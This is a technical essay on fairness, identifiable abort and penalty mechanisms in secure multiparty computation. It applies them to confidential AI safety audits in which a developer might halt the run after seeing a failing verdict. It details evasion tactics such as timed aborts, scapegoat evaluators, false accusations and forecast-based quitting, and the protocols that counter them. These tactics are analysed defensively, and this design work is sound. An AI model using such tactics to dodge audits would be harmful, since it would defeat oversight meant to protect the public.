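*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can compute some interesting functions fairly. Since 1986, most researchers had taken Cleve's theorem to rule this out. The paper's examples include the logical AND and OR of two bits and the "millionaires' problem", in which two people find out who is richer without revealing their wealth.

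The same method would work for a small audit. Suppose the developer has a secret safety grade and the evaluator has a secret threshold, both from 1 to 10, and the model passes if the grade exceeds the threshold. After a preparation stage, the parties go through ten rounds. The developer learns the verdict in the round that matches its grade, and the evaluator learns it in the round that matches its threshold. If the developer quits in round *k* before the evaluator has the verdict, the evaluator assumes that the grade was *k* and works out the verdict itself.

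With a grade of 4 and a threshold of 7, the model fails. The developer learns this in round 4 and stops. The evaluator then assumes a grade of 4, compares it with 7, and gets "fail". If the developer waits until round 6 to quit, the evaluator assumes a grade of 6 and the verdict is the same. With a threshold of 3, the model passes, and the evaluator already learned this in round 3. The developer can lie about its grade, as it can with T.

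This method works for any function with a small number of possible inputs that contains no "embedded XOR", meaning no two inputs for each party on which the function behaves like exclusive or. Gordon and colleagues also found fair functions that do contain one. In their example, the first party has three inputs and the second has two:

| | *y*₁ | *y*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 1 | 0 |
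| *x*₃ | 1 | 1 |

The top two rows form the table for exclusive or (XOR). Gordon and colleagues' protocol for this function also hides the round in which the true answer first appears, and each round switches from decoys to the true answer with probability 1/5. A party that guesses the round correctly can still deprive the other of the true answer. But the first party could also have forced a 1 in a perfectly fair run by entering *x*₃. With the probability set at 1/5, quitting has no effect on the honest party's output that the first party could not have achieved through its choice of input. Functions with an embedded XOR need more rounds, however. Gordon and colleagues prove that the number of rounds for any such function must grow faster than the logarithm of the security parameter.

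Seven years later, Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, in *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions*, settled which functions with a yes-or-no answer can be computed fairly. Their test starts with the function's table of zeros and ones, like the one above. It multiplies each row by a number, positive or negative, with the numbers adding up to 1, and then adds the resulting rows together. If some choice of numbers produces a row of all zeros or all ones, the function can be computed fairly. The test can also be applied to columns. If neither rows nor columns pass, no protocol can compute the function fairly.

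Exclusive or fails this test. Its rows, (0, 1) and (1, 0), combine with weights *w* and 1 − *w* to give (1 − *w*, *w*). These entries always add up to 1, so they can't both be 0 or both be 1. AND passes because one of its rows is already all zeros. According to Asharov and colleagues, almost all functions for which the two parties have different numbers of possible inputs can be computed fairly, while almost all functions with equal numbers cannot.

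### Partial fairness

For functions that fail the test, the parties can still keep the chance of unfairness low. In *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, Gordon and Katz (2010) define a level of security, set by an adjustable number *p*, at which no efficient algorithm can distinguish a real run from a run with the fair T with an advantage of more than 1/*p* plus a negligible amount. With *p* = 100, the protocol is fair except for an error of about 1%.

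Some earlier proposals had the parties exchange answers that begin as noise and become more reliable each round. Gordon and Katz object that nobody can estimate how confident an attacker is if it already knows something about the answer, as a developer that has run practice prompts does. Quitting early can also distort the honest party's result. Suppose two parties each draw a secret number at random from a million possibilities and check whether the numbers match. They should match one time in a million, but if one party quits in the first round, the other is left with an almost random bit, so it gets "match" about half the time.

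Gordon and Katz instead use a hidden switching round, before which the developer receives decoy answers and after which it receives the true one. If each decoy equals the true answer with probability at least α, a developer that tries to stop exactly at the switch succeeds with probability at most 1/(α*r*), even if it knows the true answer in advance. The designers must therefore make the decoys plausible enough that α is sufficiently large.

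One way is to compute each decoy from the developer's real input and a randomly chosen input for the evaluator. If the evaluator has *N* possible inputs, the random one matches the real one with probability 1/*N*, so α is at least 1/*N* and *pN* rounds suffice. This is no use for a secret test, because the developer has to know the list of possible inputs, and if *N* is small enough to be practical, it can run its model on all of them beforehand.

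The other way depends on the number of possible answers, *Z*. With probability 1/*p*, the protocol replaces the decoy with an answer picked at random from all *Z*. This makes α at least 1/(*pZ*), so *p*²*Z* rounds suffice. The protocol replaces the decoy only occasionally because a random answer can leave an honest party with a result that no input could have produced.

But Gordon and Katz prove that, for some functions with huge numbers of inputs and answers, no protocol can reach any *p* above 2, up to a vanishing margin. With huge numbers of inputs but only two answers, partial fairness is always possible but may conflict with ordinary security with abort. Their example is again checking whether two long secrets match. Under security with abort, an honest party must never accept a false "match". The protocol therefore can't use "match" as a decoy, so whoever sees it first knows it is real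 and can quit. For this function, no protocol can combine security with abort and partial fairness for *p* above 4, again up to a vanishing margin.

### A pass-or-fail audit

Cleve's theorem by itself does not rule out a fair pass-or-fail audit. In the table for the 1,000-prompt test, each row is a possible model and each column a possible set of prompts. With a fixed grading program, a model that gives the same blatantly harmful reply to every prompt fails every test, so its row is all zeros and the function meets the criterion of Asharov and colleagues. In their protocol for this case, the evaluator's fallback just before the hidden switch is always "fail", so a developer that sees its true verdict first and quits then leaves the evaluator with "fail".

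The protocol would need too many rounds to audit a large model. Asharov and colleagues treat the number of possible inputs as a constant. When one row is all zeros, their proof works if the chance of switching in each round is at most 1/(4 × number of possible models × number of possible tests). With ten possible models and ten possible tests, that is 1/400, and about 11,000 rounds make it almost certain that the switch happens before the run ends. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, a number with about 4.8 billion digits, and no protocol could run for that many rounds.

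Partial fairness looks more promising because a verdict has only two values. By Gordon and Katz's formula, 2*p*² rounds suffice for an error of 1/*p*, whatever the size of the model. That is 200 rounds for an error of 10% and 20,000 for 1%. If the audit instead reported the number of harmful replies, from 0 to 1,000, it would take about 500 times as many rounds.

Suppose a developer plans to quit at the first "fail" in a run of 20,000 rounds. Most decoys may well be passes, since random text is unlikely to provoke a harmful reply. But in one round out of 100 the decoy is a random verdict, so at least one decoy in 200 is a "fail". The developer will therefore almost certainly stop at a decoy. Its chance of stopping at the true verdict is about 1%, which matches the formula.

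The rounds take little work, since each side sends only a share of a verdict and an authentication tag, but the decoys take far more. As written, the preparation stage computes one decoy for each side in every round, and most of them require running a model on a full set of prompts under encryption. For 20,000 rounds, that is about 40,000 encrypted tests, which would take about 250 years at the earlier estimate of roughly two days per test for GPT-Neo on a local network. Even allowing an error of 10%, the preparation would take two and a half years. A protocol designed for audits might use decoys that need less computation.

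Before the switch, the evaluator's fallback is the verdict on a model with random weights, which produces gibberish and probably passes. After a halt, a "fail" is therefore almost certainly genuine, but a "pass" may only be the verdict on the random model.

A developer in an audit normally wants to hide only a "fail", whereas an attacker in Cleve's coin-toss proof may want either result. If the parties agree to record every halt as a "fail", a developer that quits after seeing "fail" still leaves the correct verdict, even in a protocol with no fairness guarantee. The protocol is still unfair, because a developer that sees "pass" can quit and leave a false "fail". It might do this to get another run and learn more about the prompts. A server crash would also be recorded as a "fail", so a "fail" from a halted run is weaker evidence about the model than a verdict from a completed one.

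### When only the evaluator gets the verdict

These difficulties all arise because both sides receive the result. Halevi, Ishai and colleagues write in *On Fully Secure MPC with Solitary Output* (2019) that fairness is "clearly not an issue" for functions that give output to only one party. Asharov likewise counts these functions among those that are easy to compute fairly.

With a garbled circuit, for example, the evaluator computes the verdict and keeps it to itself. If the developer quits before the evaluator has everything it needs, neither side learns the verdict. If the developer quits later, the evaluator can finish alone. The developer therefore never knows the verdict while the evaluator does not. Cleve's attack fails here because the developer's own fallback gives it no information about the evaluator's output, which it would need to time its exit.

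For a single evaluator, this is far more efficient than running thousands of decoy rounds. It can't be used in the zero-knowledge designs, where the developer always knows the score first, and it doesn't stop a developer that expects to fail from withdrawing beforehand.

The drawback for the developer is that the evaluator can now suppress or misreport the result. The computation could sign the verdict with a key that neither side holds alone, so that the evaluator could not alter it. The evaluator could still withhold a "pass".

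The evaluator must also avoid revealing the verdict early. Suppose an audit covers twelve kinds of hazard in twelve separate runs, and the evaluator asks for extra prompts whenever the model fails one. The developer can then infer the early results and halt the later runs. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing all twelve runs in advance and acting on the results only after the last run ends.

With several evaluators, the argument holds only if the developer controls none of those who receive the verdict. A corrupt evaluator could pass the verdict to the developer, who could then stop the run before the other evaluators receive it. The parties could instead name one trusted evaluator as the only recipient. Halevi and colleagues show that many useful functions can have guaranteed output when only one party receives the result, however many parties are corrupt. This includes some functions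 for which guaranteed output is impossible when everyone receives the result. It does not include every function, so a group that wants this guarantee has to check whether it is possible for the test it plans to run.

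## Protocols that identify the party who stopped

Giving the verdict to only one evaluator prevents the developer from seeing a bad result first. This helps little when several evaluators need the result, or when a regulator who took no part in the run must decide who stopped it. Identifiable abort, under which the honest parties agree on at least one corrupt party after a halt, suits these cases better. Cryptographers have known since 1987 how to achieve it against any number of corrupt parties, and much of the later work has tried to make it more efficient.

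### Commit, broadcast, prove

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found the first method for identifying the party who stopped. They start with a protocol that is secure only if everyone follows the rules, and they make each party prove that it does. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release* (Cohen, Doerner and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the steps.

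Each party first publishes a commitment to its input, which is the weights for the developer and the prompts for each evaluator. The parties then fix the random numbers each will use. The developer commits to a random string, the others then publish a random string of their own, and the developer must use the sum of the two. The developer cannot choose this sum, and nobody else knows it. From then on, the developer's input, its random numbers and the messages it has received determine the only correct next message it can send.

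In the earlier example of secret shares, the developer hid a weight of 7 by drawing the random number 52 and sending 55. If it has committed to both 7 and 52, 55 is the only share it can honestly send. It broadcasts 55 with a zero-knowledge proof that it follows from the committed values. The other parties can check the proof without learning either value, and the developer cannot produce a valid proof for 56.

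Everyone checks every message, and because all messages go over a broadcast channel, everyone reaches the same conclusion. A party whose proof fails is corrupt. The others also treat a party as corrupt if it has sent nothing by the end of the round, because the theory assumes that an honest party's messages always arrive on time. The honest parties can therefore agree on a culprit without relying on one another's reports.

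The proofs make this method slow. Many steps of a protocol involve encryption, and a party has to prove that it carried out each operation of the encryption correctly. Ishai and colleagues wrote in 2014 that, as far as they knew, every existing protocol with identifiable abort worked this way.

### Why secrets shared in pairs are not enough

Protocols with ordinary security with abort often use cheaper checks that work between two parties at a time. Suppose the developer holds the number 7 and must not change it later. Evaluator A holds a secret key consisting of two numbers, 3 and 10, and the developer holds a tag, 3 × 7 + 10 = 31, without knowing the key. If the developer later claims that its number was 8, it needs the tag 34, which it can only guess. (Real systems use much larger numbers.)

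A can detect the change, but evaluators B and C cannot tell who is lying, because they see only that the tag and the key don't match. If A falsely says that its key was 3 and 11, the correct tag for 7 becomes 32, and the honest developer's 31 looks like a forgery.

Ishai, Ostrovsky and Seyalioglu proved in *Identifying Cheaters without an Honest Majority* (2012) that some functions cannot be computed with both identifiable abort and unconditional security, even if the parties have a broadcast channel and a trusted source gives each pair any joint secrets they want. Unconditional security holds even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Pairwise secrets are enough to achieve it with ordinary abort, but identifying the culprit requires more than these secrets and a broadcast channel.

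The same paper explains why outsiders find it harder than participants to identify who cheated. Suppose a regulator's server reconstructs a secret from everyone's shares and must identify who altered theirs. If half of the parties are corrupt, they can create and submit a new set of shares for a false secret. The server then receives two groups of shares, each internally consistent, and cannot determine which is genuine. The honest parties can still identify the cheaters because each knows which group it belongs to. A regulator could avoid this tie by recording a public key before the run for checking signatures on the genuine shares.

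Two years later, Ishai and colleagues avoided the pairwise limit by using random data correlated across all the parties at once. A setup stage gives the developer a random string and a signature on it. Nobody knows the signing key, and each party has its own secret key for checking signatures. To commit to the bits 1011 using the random string 0110, the developer broadcasts their exclusive or, 1101. It opens the commitment by broadcasting 0110 and the signature. It is practically impossible to construct a signature that one honest party accepts and another rejects, so everyone agrees on whether the opening is valid, whereas only A could check an opening that used the tag.

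To create this data without a trusted dealer, the parties commit to their random numbers and run an ordinary protocol that is secure with abort. If it halts, everyone opens those commitments, and the honest parties replay the run to find the first message that breaks the rules. This reveals nothing important because nobody has entered any weights or prompts yet. The 2012 theorem does not rule this out because it treats pairwise tools as black boxes, whereas a real protocol produces messages that others can replay.

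A party might halt only after seeing the output of this setup stage, and opening the random numbers at that point would cause problems for the security proof. The stage therefore first produces signed shares of its output, which the parties then broadcast. If a party broadcasts a share with an invalid signature, the others can identify that party without opening anything.

### Reducing the cost

The 2014 method still needs complicated proofs during the main computation. Baum, Orsini and Scholl (2016), in *Efficient secure multiparty computation with identifiable abort*, replaced these proofs with signatures that support arithmetic. Given signatures on two numbers, a party can derive a valid signature on their sum, so it can show that a result is correct without proving how it computed it. The number of messages per multiplication grows with the square of the number of parties, as in a comparable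 protocol without identification. The preparation, however, takes at least *n* times as much computation for *n* parties as preparation without identification, according to *Cheater Identification on a Budget* (Baum, Melissaris and colleagues, 2023). For a developer and four evaluators, that is at least five times as much.

Both of these protocols need more rounds of messages for deeper computations, which is a problem on slow connections. *Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability* (Baum, Orsini and colleagues, 2020) uses garbled circuits to keep the number of rounds constant. The parties build the circuit jointly, and each commits to the keys it contributes. If the circuit fails, they open commitments to find out who supplied a bad value, and the number they open doesn't depend on the circuit's size. The designers expect the commitments to add two to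 three times the communication that the main garbling step needs.

They must also broadcast the garbled circuit, which protocols without identification can avoid by sending the pieces to a single party. The broadcast takes 4*n*² × 128 bits per AND gate at the usual security level, or 1,600 bytes with five parties. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes a few hundred such gates by the ordinary method, and a model with a billion weights performs about a billion multiplications for each word or word fragment it processes. Each word or fragment would therefore require hundreds of terabytes of broadcast data. The protocol may suit a small grading program, but it can't run a language model.

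In the 2020 protocol, a public bulletin board lets outsiders verify the result or identify a cheater. Rivinius later designed a protocol for clients who hand their data to a group of servers. Each client performs only a few lightweight cryptographic operations per input, and the servers do most of the computation. Some two-party protocols instead produce a compact certificate of cheating, and Baum and colleagues cite one that is under 400 bytes. Such a certificate relies on messages that the cheater signed, so it doesn't help against a developer that stops sending them.

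The protocol in *Cheater Identification on a Budget* also replays failed runs. Its parties sign every message they exchange, so there is a record if one of them cheats. The paper estimates that each party sends about 2(*n* − 1) numbers per multiplication. A comparable protocol without identification has two versions, which send 4 and 12 during the main computation, but the version that sends 4 requires more preparation. The new protocol is competitive with five parties, when it sends about 8, but with sixty it sends about 118.

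Cohen and colleagues also reveal secrets after a failure, but only some of them and in a fixed order, so that honest parties can clear themselves. This "vindicating release" works best during preparation, before the secrets have any connection to the real inputs. Compared with the same building blocks without identification, it needs about 50% more bandwidth and three more rounds if the run finishes, or about 100% more bandwidth and six more rounds if it aborts. These figures come from formulas and exclude the overhead of the broadcast channel, which the new version needs for all its data, while the original uses private lines.

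The method also works for threshold signatures, in which several parties hold pieces of a signing key and have to cooperate to sign. The resulting protocol needs about three times the bandwidth of the one it builds on. When signing fails, the parties identify a cheater but can try again, even with that party, since otherwise one cheater could permanently lock everyone out of the key.

### False accusations

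A party that wants to stop a run can also accuse someone else of cheating. In Cohen and colleagues' signing protocol, a complaint forces one side of the disputed step to open its secret values, and everyone compares them with the public commitments. If the values don't match, the others know who cheated; if they match, the others treat the accuser as corrupt. Near the end of signing, opening these values would expose the key, so each party instead gives a zero-knowledge proof that its contribution was correct.

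*TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) considers servers that falsely report a failure. In its system, two servers, assumed not to collude, share the work of adding up many clients' updates, so that an organization can train a model on the clients' data without seeing any single update. In Elsa, an earlier system of this kind, the servers jointly check every client's data. If a check fails, an honest server can't tell whether the client sent bad data or the other server lied about the check. A corrupt server can therefore stop the run and let a client take the blame.

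In TAPAS, each client sends its encrypted update and a set of commitments to the first server, and sends the secrets that decrypt the update to the second. The second server recomputes the commitments from those secrets and sends fingerprints of them to the first, which compares them with its own. The second server later sends the sum of the secrets, which the first checks against the combined commitments. Signatures tie all of these values to the parties that sent them. Identifiable abort is guaranteed only once the servers begin to exchange messages, and according to the paper, the first server cannot always tell whether an inconsistency comes from the client or the second server. In that case, the first server can drop the client or stop the protocol.

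TAPAS is 17.5 times as fast as Elsa on updates of 262,144 numbers. In one version, however, identification makes the second server's work grow with the length of the update, unlike in the basic design. Two servers running an audit could have a similar dispute, for example if one claimed that the evaluator's prompts had failed a format check.

Some protocols don't always narrow the blame to one party. In *SLIDE* (2026), a failed check reveals either a new corrupt party or a new pair of parties in dispute, at least one of which must be corrupt. Five parties can form only ten pairs, so checks can fail only a limited number of times and the computation can eventually finish. But few people would be satisfied with a public finding that "either the developer or evaluator B cheated".

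*LaTSEC* (Arzaki, Esgin and colleagues, 2026), a threshold signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, avoids complaints by letting anyone check each party's contribution directly. A simplified version uses ordinary numbers. Suppose 10 is a public number and 2 is a party's secret, so the party's public "abort key" is 10 × 2 = 20. For each signature, the party picks a fresh random number, say 3, and publishes 10 × 3 = 30. It then receives a challenge, say 4, and has to reply with 4 × 2 + 3 = 11. Anyone can check that 10 × 11 equals 4 × 20 + 30, and a reply of 12 would fail this check. In the real scheme, large matrices replace the 10 so nobody can work out the secret by division, and the reply also has to be small.

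LaTSEC identifies the culprit without any further messages. With 60 parties, each sends 61.6 kilobytes per signature, compared with 852 kilobytes in Olingo, a scheme that attaches proofs. But LaTSEC's signatures are almost four times as large as Olingo's, it needs a trusted dealer to hand out the keys, and it tolerates only six corrupt parties out of 60. A large panel of institutions could use it to sign an audit verdict, but a developer and a single evaluator could not.

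Old messages can also support a false accusation. *On Identifiable Aborts* (2022), an essay on the practical problems of these protocols, warns that each signed message must identify the run it belongs to. Suppose a developer signs a commitment to one model in March and to another in June. If the signed messages don't identify their runs, an evaluator could present both as proof that the developer sent conflicting commitments in the same audit.

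### Silence and network failure

If the developer sends nothing, the evaluator has no message to check and, on a private channel, can't prove that none was sent. According to Kondi and Ravi's *Separating Broadcast from Cheater Identification* (2025), the standard remedy is to broadcast every message.

Kondi and Ravi note that the broadcast channel may require the most resources of any part of a real system. Parties that have a directory of signature keys can build one from ordinary messages, but with *t* corrupt parties, a protocol that doesn't use randomness needs *t* + 1 rounds for each broadcast. With a developer and four evaluators, if any four of the five may be corrupt, each broadcast takes five rounds. A blockchain can serve as the channel, but it adds delays, fees and dependence on an outside system. A central coordinator is simpler, but if it secretly drops the developer's messages,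 everyone will blame the developer.

An audit could avoid most of this overhead by using the public channel only for disputes. The parties in *Cheater Identification on a Budget* likewise have to broadcast their messages only if a corrupt party forces them to. In an audit, the developer would normally send its data straight to the evaluator. If the evaluator claimed that a message was missing, the developer would post it, encrypted, on a board that both sides and the regulator can read. The evaluator would therefore gain nothing by lying about a missing message, and a developer that had withheld one would have to post it or let the regulator see that it had not.

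Kondi and Ravi have another solution for groups with an honest majority. Each party that receives nothing from the sender signs a statement saying so. If at most *t* parties are corrupt, *t* + 1 such statements make a certificate that outsiders can check. For example, five parties with at most two corrupt need three statements. As with selective identifiable abort, the parties may identify different culprits, but allowing this removes the need for a true broadcast channel. In Kondi and Ravi's threshold signature protocol, the computation takes 15 milliseconds for three parties and 480 for ten, even when a party cheats, though network delays would probably matter more.

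They also prove that this cannot work without an honest majority, even with a directory of keys. A corrupt majority could certify that an honest developer had sent nothing. If the developer controls two of the four evaluators, the two honest ones can't collect three statements against it. The method can never work for an audit between one developer and one evaluator, so that audit needs a board run by somebody else.

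Even a perfect board doesn't show whether a party refused, crashed or lost its connection. *On Identifiable Aborts* describes a network that splits in two, so the parties on each side believe that those on the other have gone offline. A hostile evaluator could also cause an outage deliberately, by flooding the developer's servers with traffic just before a deadline, and then accuse the developer of stopping. Such an attack is fairly easy to notice but may be hard to trace.

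Invalid signatures cause a similar problem. If a message arrives in the developer's name but its signature is invalid, the evaluator can't accept it or blame the developer for it, because anyone could have sent it. The evaluator can discard the message and keep waiting, but if no valid message arrives, it again has to work out why.

The essay therefore argues for a human investigation rather than automatic penalties, which an attacker might be able to direct at an honest party. Kondi and Ravi suggest separate certificates for sending nothing and for sending something false, so that whoever sets the penalties can be more lenient about silence, up to a point. An audit agreement could adopt this distinction, since a false message with a valid signature is much stronger evidence of misconduct than a missed deadline.

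The agreement could also allow the developer to send a missing message late. If the developer has committed to its input and random numbers, it can only send the message it already owed, so extra time doesn't let it change its model. An ordinary outage should end within hours or days. If the developer still hasn't sent the message after a week, and its other services are working, a technical excuse becomes hard to believe. However, a developer that already knows the verdict would have longer to decide whether to release it, so the agreement needs a final deadline.

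### A scapegoat and a missing score

A developer can let an evaluator it secretly controls, C, take the blame. Suppose the verdict becomes readable only when all parties have published their shares. The honest evaluators publish theirs first. The developer and C combine these with their own two shares and learn that the model failed. The developer then publishes its share on time, while C sends nothing.

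Everyone correctly blames C, and the public record shows that the developer followed every rule. A stricter protocol that identified everyone who broke the rules would make no difference, because the developer broke none that the others could observe. If the others exclude C and start again, a developer that controls a second evaluator can halt the audit again. Somebody would have to investigate who owns or pays the evaluators to discover that the developer controls C. Choosing evaluators independently of the developer would make such an arrangement harder to set up.

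Identifying the party who stopped also doesn't give the honest evaluators a score. Kondi and Ravi argue that identifying a culprit can be more useful than guaranteed output. Their main example is a company that splits a signing key across several of its own servers. After a failure, the company cares more about finding the compromised server than about getting one signature. The argument is less convincing for an audit, where the score is the purpose of the run. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) describes a way to recover the missing shares and finish, but it relies on a semi-trusted outside party.

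Messages on a public board can at least show whether the developer stopped before anyone had published a share of the verdict or after all the evaluators had published theirs, when the developer could already have read the result.

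## Protocols that remove the advantage of stopping

A developer that has read a bad verdict has a reason to stop, even if everyone will know who stopped. Several protocols try to remove that reason by making the developer decide whether to continue before it can read the verdict, or by making it lose more than it gains from stopping. Cleve's theorem rules out general fairness between two parties who only exchange messages, so each of these protocols needs something extra, such as a slow calculation, an outside party or money.

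### Sealing the verdict for an hour

A time-lock puzzle is an encrypted message that anyone can open, but only after a long calculation that extra computers can't speed up. The classic version encrypts the message using the result of squaring a number many times. Starting from 3 and keeping only the remainder after division by 77, repeated squaring gives 9, 4, 16, 25 and so on, and each step needs the result of the one before. The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut by knowing that 77 = 7 × 11, which reveals that the remainders of the powers of 3 repeat whenever the exponent increases by 60. Since 2^1000 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60, 1,000 squarings give the same remainder as 3^16, which is 25. Real puzzles replace 77 with a number hundreds of digits long, which nobody else can factor.

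*TARDIS*, by Baum, David and colleagues, uses these puzzles to achieve output-independent abort, under which a party must decide whether to stop before it can learn the output. The developer and the evaluator first run an ordinary two-party protocol that gives each a share of the verdict. Each commits to its share, and a check confirms that it committed to the right one. Each then seals its share in a puzzle and sends the puzzle to the other.

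Suppose every message arrives within a minute and a puzzle takes an hour to solve. The evaluator sends its puzzle at noon, so the developer can't read the evaluator's share before one o'clock. If the developer's puzzle hasn't arrived by then, the evaluator records an abort and ignores anything that comes later. The developer therefore has to decide whether to abort without knowing the verdict. Once it has sent its puzzle, it can't stop the evaluator from learning the verdict, because the evaluator can solve the puzzle without the developer's help.

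This gets around Cleve's theorem because the attacker in his proof decides when to quit by calculating what it would output if the other party stopped responding. Here that calculation takes an hour, and the developer has to decide sooner. Some such delay seems unavoidable, since earlier work showed that a fair coin toss that works even if all parties but one are malicious implies delay functions, which take a known time to compute. *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions* (Ball, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows the converse, that delay functions are enough for such a toss.

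The *TARDIS* proof also relies on a programmable random oracle, an idealized hash function whose values can be chosen as the proof proceeds. Showing that a puzzle leaks nothing requires constructing a convincing fake before the verdict is known. Anyone can eventually open the fake, so its contents must match the later verdict, and choosing the hash values afterwards makes this possible. Baum and colleagues prove that any protocol with output-independent abort needs an assumption of this kind to stay secure when it runs alongside arbitrary other protocols.

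Output-independent abort is weaker than fairness, because a developer that withholds its puzzle can still solve the evaluator's and learn the verdict when the evaluator can't. If the evaluator grants a second run after every breakdown, the developer can use this to choose which verdicts to release, just as it could without the puzzles. It withholds its puzzle, blames a crash, and reads the verdict in private. It then asks for another run on the same prompts and finishes it if the model passed, or abandons the audit if the model failed. Using fresh prompts for the second run would help only when the model is close to the limit.

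*CRAFT*, by Baum, David and colleagues, extends the method to any number of parties, all but one of whom may be corrupt. The honest parties have to agree on who missed the deadline, which is hard because their clocks may have started at slightly different times. Every party therefore broadcasts a regular "heartbeat" message, and if one goes missing, everyone stops before anyone has learned anything. Once all the parties have announced that they are ready, they send their puzzles at nearly the same moment.

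As an example of the check on the shares, suppose the developer's share is 7 and the protocol has also given it a random number, 20. The developer commits to both numbers. The parties then toss coins to pick a multiplier, say 3, and the protocol publishes 20 + 3 × 7 = 41. To claim a share of 8, the developer would have to pair it with 17 to reach 41, and it would have had to commit to 17 before anyone knew the multiplier.

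*TARDIS* assumes everyone solves puzzles equally fast, whereas *CRAFT* allows for an attacker with better hardware. If a developer might open an hour-long puzzle in six minutes, the evaluators have to stop accepting puzzles after six minutes, although they need the full hour to solve them. Messages must reliably arrive within those six minutes, or an honest developer with a bad connection will be listed as a cheater. The designers of an audit would therefore need a good estimate of the worst network delay and the fastest hardware a developer could get.

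### Stopping on a forecast

Output-independent abort limits only what a party can learn from the run before deciding whether to abort. In its ideal model, T asks the corrupt parties whether they want to abort before it gives them the output, and their answer may depend on anything they already know. The developer can therefore stop because of its results on practice prompts, while the evaluator's puzzle is still sealed.

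Suppose 100 developers each have a model that gave 30 harmful replies to 1,000 practice prompts. By the earlier estimate, about 92 would fail the secret test and 8 would pass. If the developers can stop the audit after reading the verdict, they can hide the 92 failures and publish the 8 passes. If they have to decide before seeing it, they can still hide all 92 failures by stopping every time, and they lose only the 8 passes.

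If 100 developers each have 12 harmful replies, about 8 of the developers would fail. To hide those 8 failures, all 100 would have to stop and give up 92 passes, so most would presumably finish. Output-independent abort therefore mainly exposes failures that developers don't expect.

Better cryptography can't close this gap, because the forecast comes from outside the protocol. The evaluator can make forecasts less accurate by writing prompts that differ from any practice set. It could also have the developer agree by contract, before private testing begins, to complete the audit, though the developer could still break the contract.

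### An arbiter for disputes

If both sides trust the same outsider, the outsider could run the whole test. Optimistic protocols involve the outsider, or arbiter, only when something goes wrong. *Fairness in an Unfair World* (Choudhuri, Green and colleagues) cites a long series of such protocols, first for exchanging items such as signatures and later for two-party computation.

In a typical version, each party starts with a share of the verdict. It encrypts this share with the arbiter's public key and sends it to the other party with a zero-knowledge proof that the encryption contains the right share. The two parties swap their unencrypted shares only after this step. If the developer takes the evaluator's share and sends nothing back, the evaluator brings the developer's encrypted share to the arbiter, who decrypts it.

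A developer might abuse the arbiter's service by taking the evaluator's encrypted share straight to the arbiter without sending anything of its own. To prevent this, the arbiter decrypts a share only for a party that hands over its own share, which the arbiter then passes on to the other party. The arbiter sees no weights or prompts, and the two parties can also hide the verdict from it by agreeing on a random mask beforehand.

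The developer can still leave before it sends its encrypted share, but at that point it has learned nothing. The main weakness is that the arbiter could collude with the developer, decrypt the evaluator's share and give the evaluator nothing. Choudhuri and colleagues object that parties may struggle to find someone they both trust for such a specific task. This seems less of a problem in an audit, where a regulator or standards body could serve as arbiter and would have little to do in most runs.

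The semi-trusted party in *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* instead rescues a computation partway through. A client splits its data into shares and gives one to each of several servers. It also encrypts each share under a separate key, gives every server all the encrypted shares, and gives the decryption keys to the semi-trusted party. The encryption is homomorphic, meaning the servers can calculate with the encrypted numbers, so they keep every encrypted share up to date as the computation advances.

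When a server cheats or quits, the third party publishes that server's key. The other servers use the key to decrypt that server's current share, one of them adds the share to its own, and the computation continues without a restart. This works with up to *n* − 2 malicious servers out of *n*. If *n* − 1 servers were malicious and the third party opened all their shares, the last server could reconstruct the client's data.

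In a test with three servers and a small neural network, the protocol took 0.227 seconds per input, about 65 times as long as SPDZ, a widely used protocol that provides only security with abort. When one server misbehaved, recovering its share and finishing with the other two took 0.211 seconds, slightly less than an undisturbed run with all three. The paper's other tests used logistic regression on two small datasets, so they provide little evidence of how the protocol would perform on a language model.

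This design is a poor fit for an audit. With only two servers, *n* − 2 is zero, so a developer and an evaluator would have to bring in at least one more operator. The protocol also assumes that the client is honest, whereas an audit has two clients who distrust each other. Because every server holds all the encrypted shares and the third party holds all the keys, the third party and any one server could together recover the weights. The developer would therefore have to trust the third party heavily, and could no longer stop the run by shutting down its own server.

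### Deposits

Another approach lets the developer stop after reading the verdict but charges it a penalty. Bentov and Kumaresan (2014), in *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, study a model in which a party that aborts after receiving the output must pay an amount that everyone agreed on in advance. They build on a "claim-or-refund" transaction, in which one party locks up money that another can claim by publishing a particular secret before a deadline. If nobody does, the money goes back to its owner.

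Suppose the evaluator and the developer in an audit each hold a share of the verdict and agree on a penalty of $60 million. The evaluator locks up $60 million, which the developer can claim by publishing both shares by Wednesday. The developer then locks up $60 million, which the evaluator can claim by publishing its own share by Tuesday. On Tuesday, the evaluator publishes its share and collects the developer's deposit. The developer can now work out the verdict. If it publishes its own share by Wednesday, it collects the evaluator's deposit, and neither side has gained or lost money. If it doesn't, the evaluator gets its own deposit back and keeps the developer's $60 million.

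The evaluator has to deposit first, because otherwise it could take the developer's money before locking up any of its own. It would also have to raise $60 million, which many nonprofits could not do. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, could instead hold a deposit from the developer alone.

In *Insured MPC*, a later protocol with penalties, the parties commit to their shares, combine the commitments into a commitment to the output, and then open it. Baum and colleagues point out that a party can still learn the output from the others and then refuse to open its own commitment. The deposit must therefore be large enough to deter a party that has already seen the worst possible result.

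How large is that? Let *L* be the developer's loss if a failure becomes public, *p* the probability it assigns to failing, and *D* the deposit. Assume for now that a pass brings no gain and that a halt costs nothing except the deposit. A developer that has read "fail" will finish only if *D* is greater than *L*. A developer that has to decide before reading the verdict compares *D* with its expected loss, *pL*. If a public failure would cost $50 million, the earlier forecasts give the following minimum deposits:

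| Harmful replies to 1,000 practice prompts | Chance of failing | Deposit needed if the developer decides blind | Deposit needed if it has read "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8% | $4 million | $50 million |
| 20 | 50% | $25 million | $50 million |
| 30 | 92% | $46 million | $50 million |

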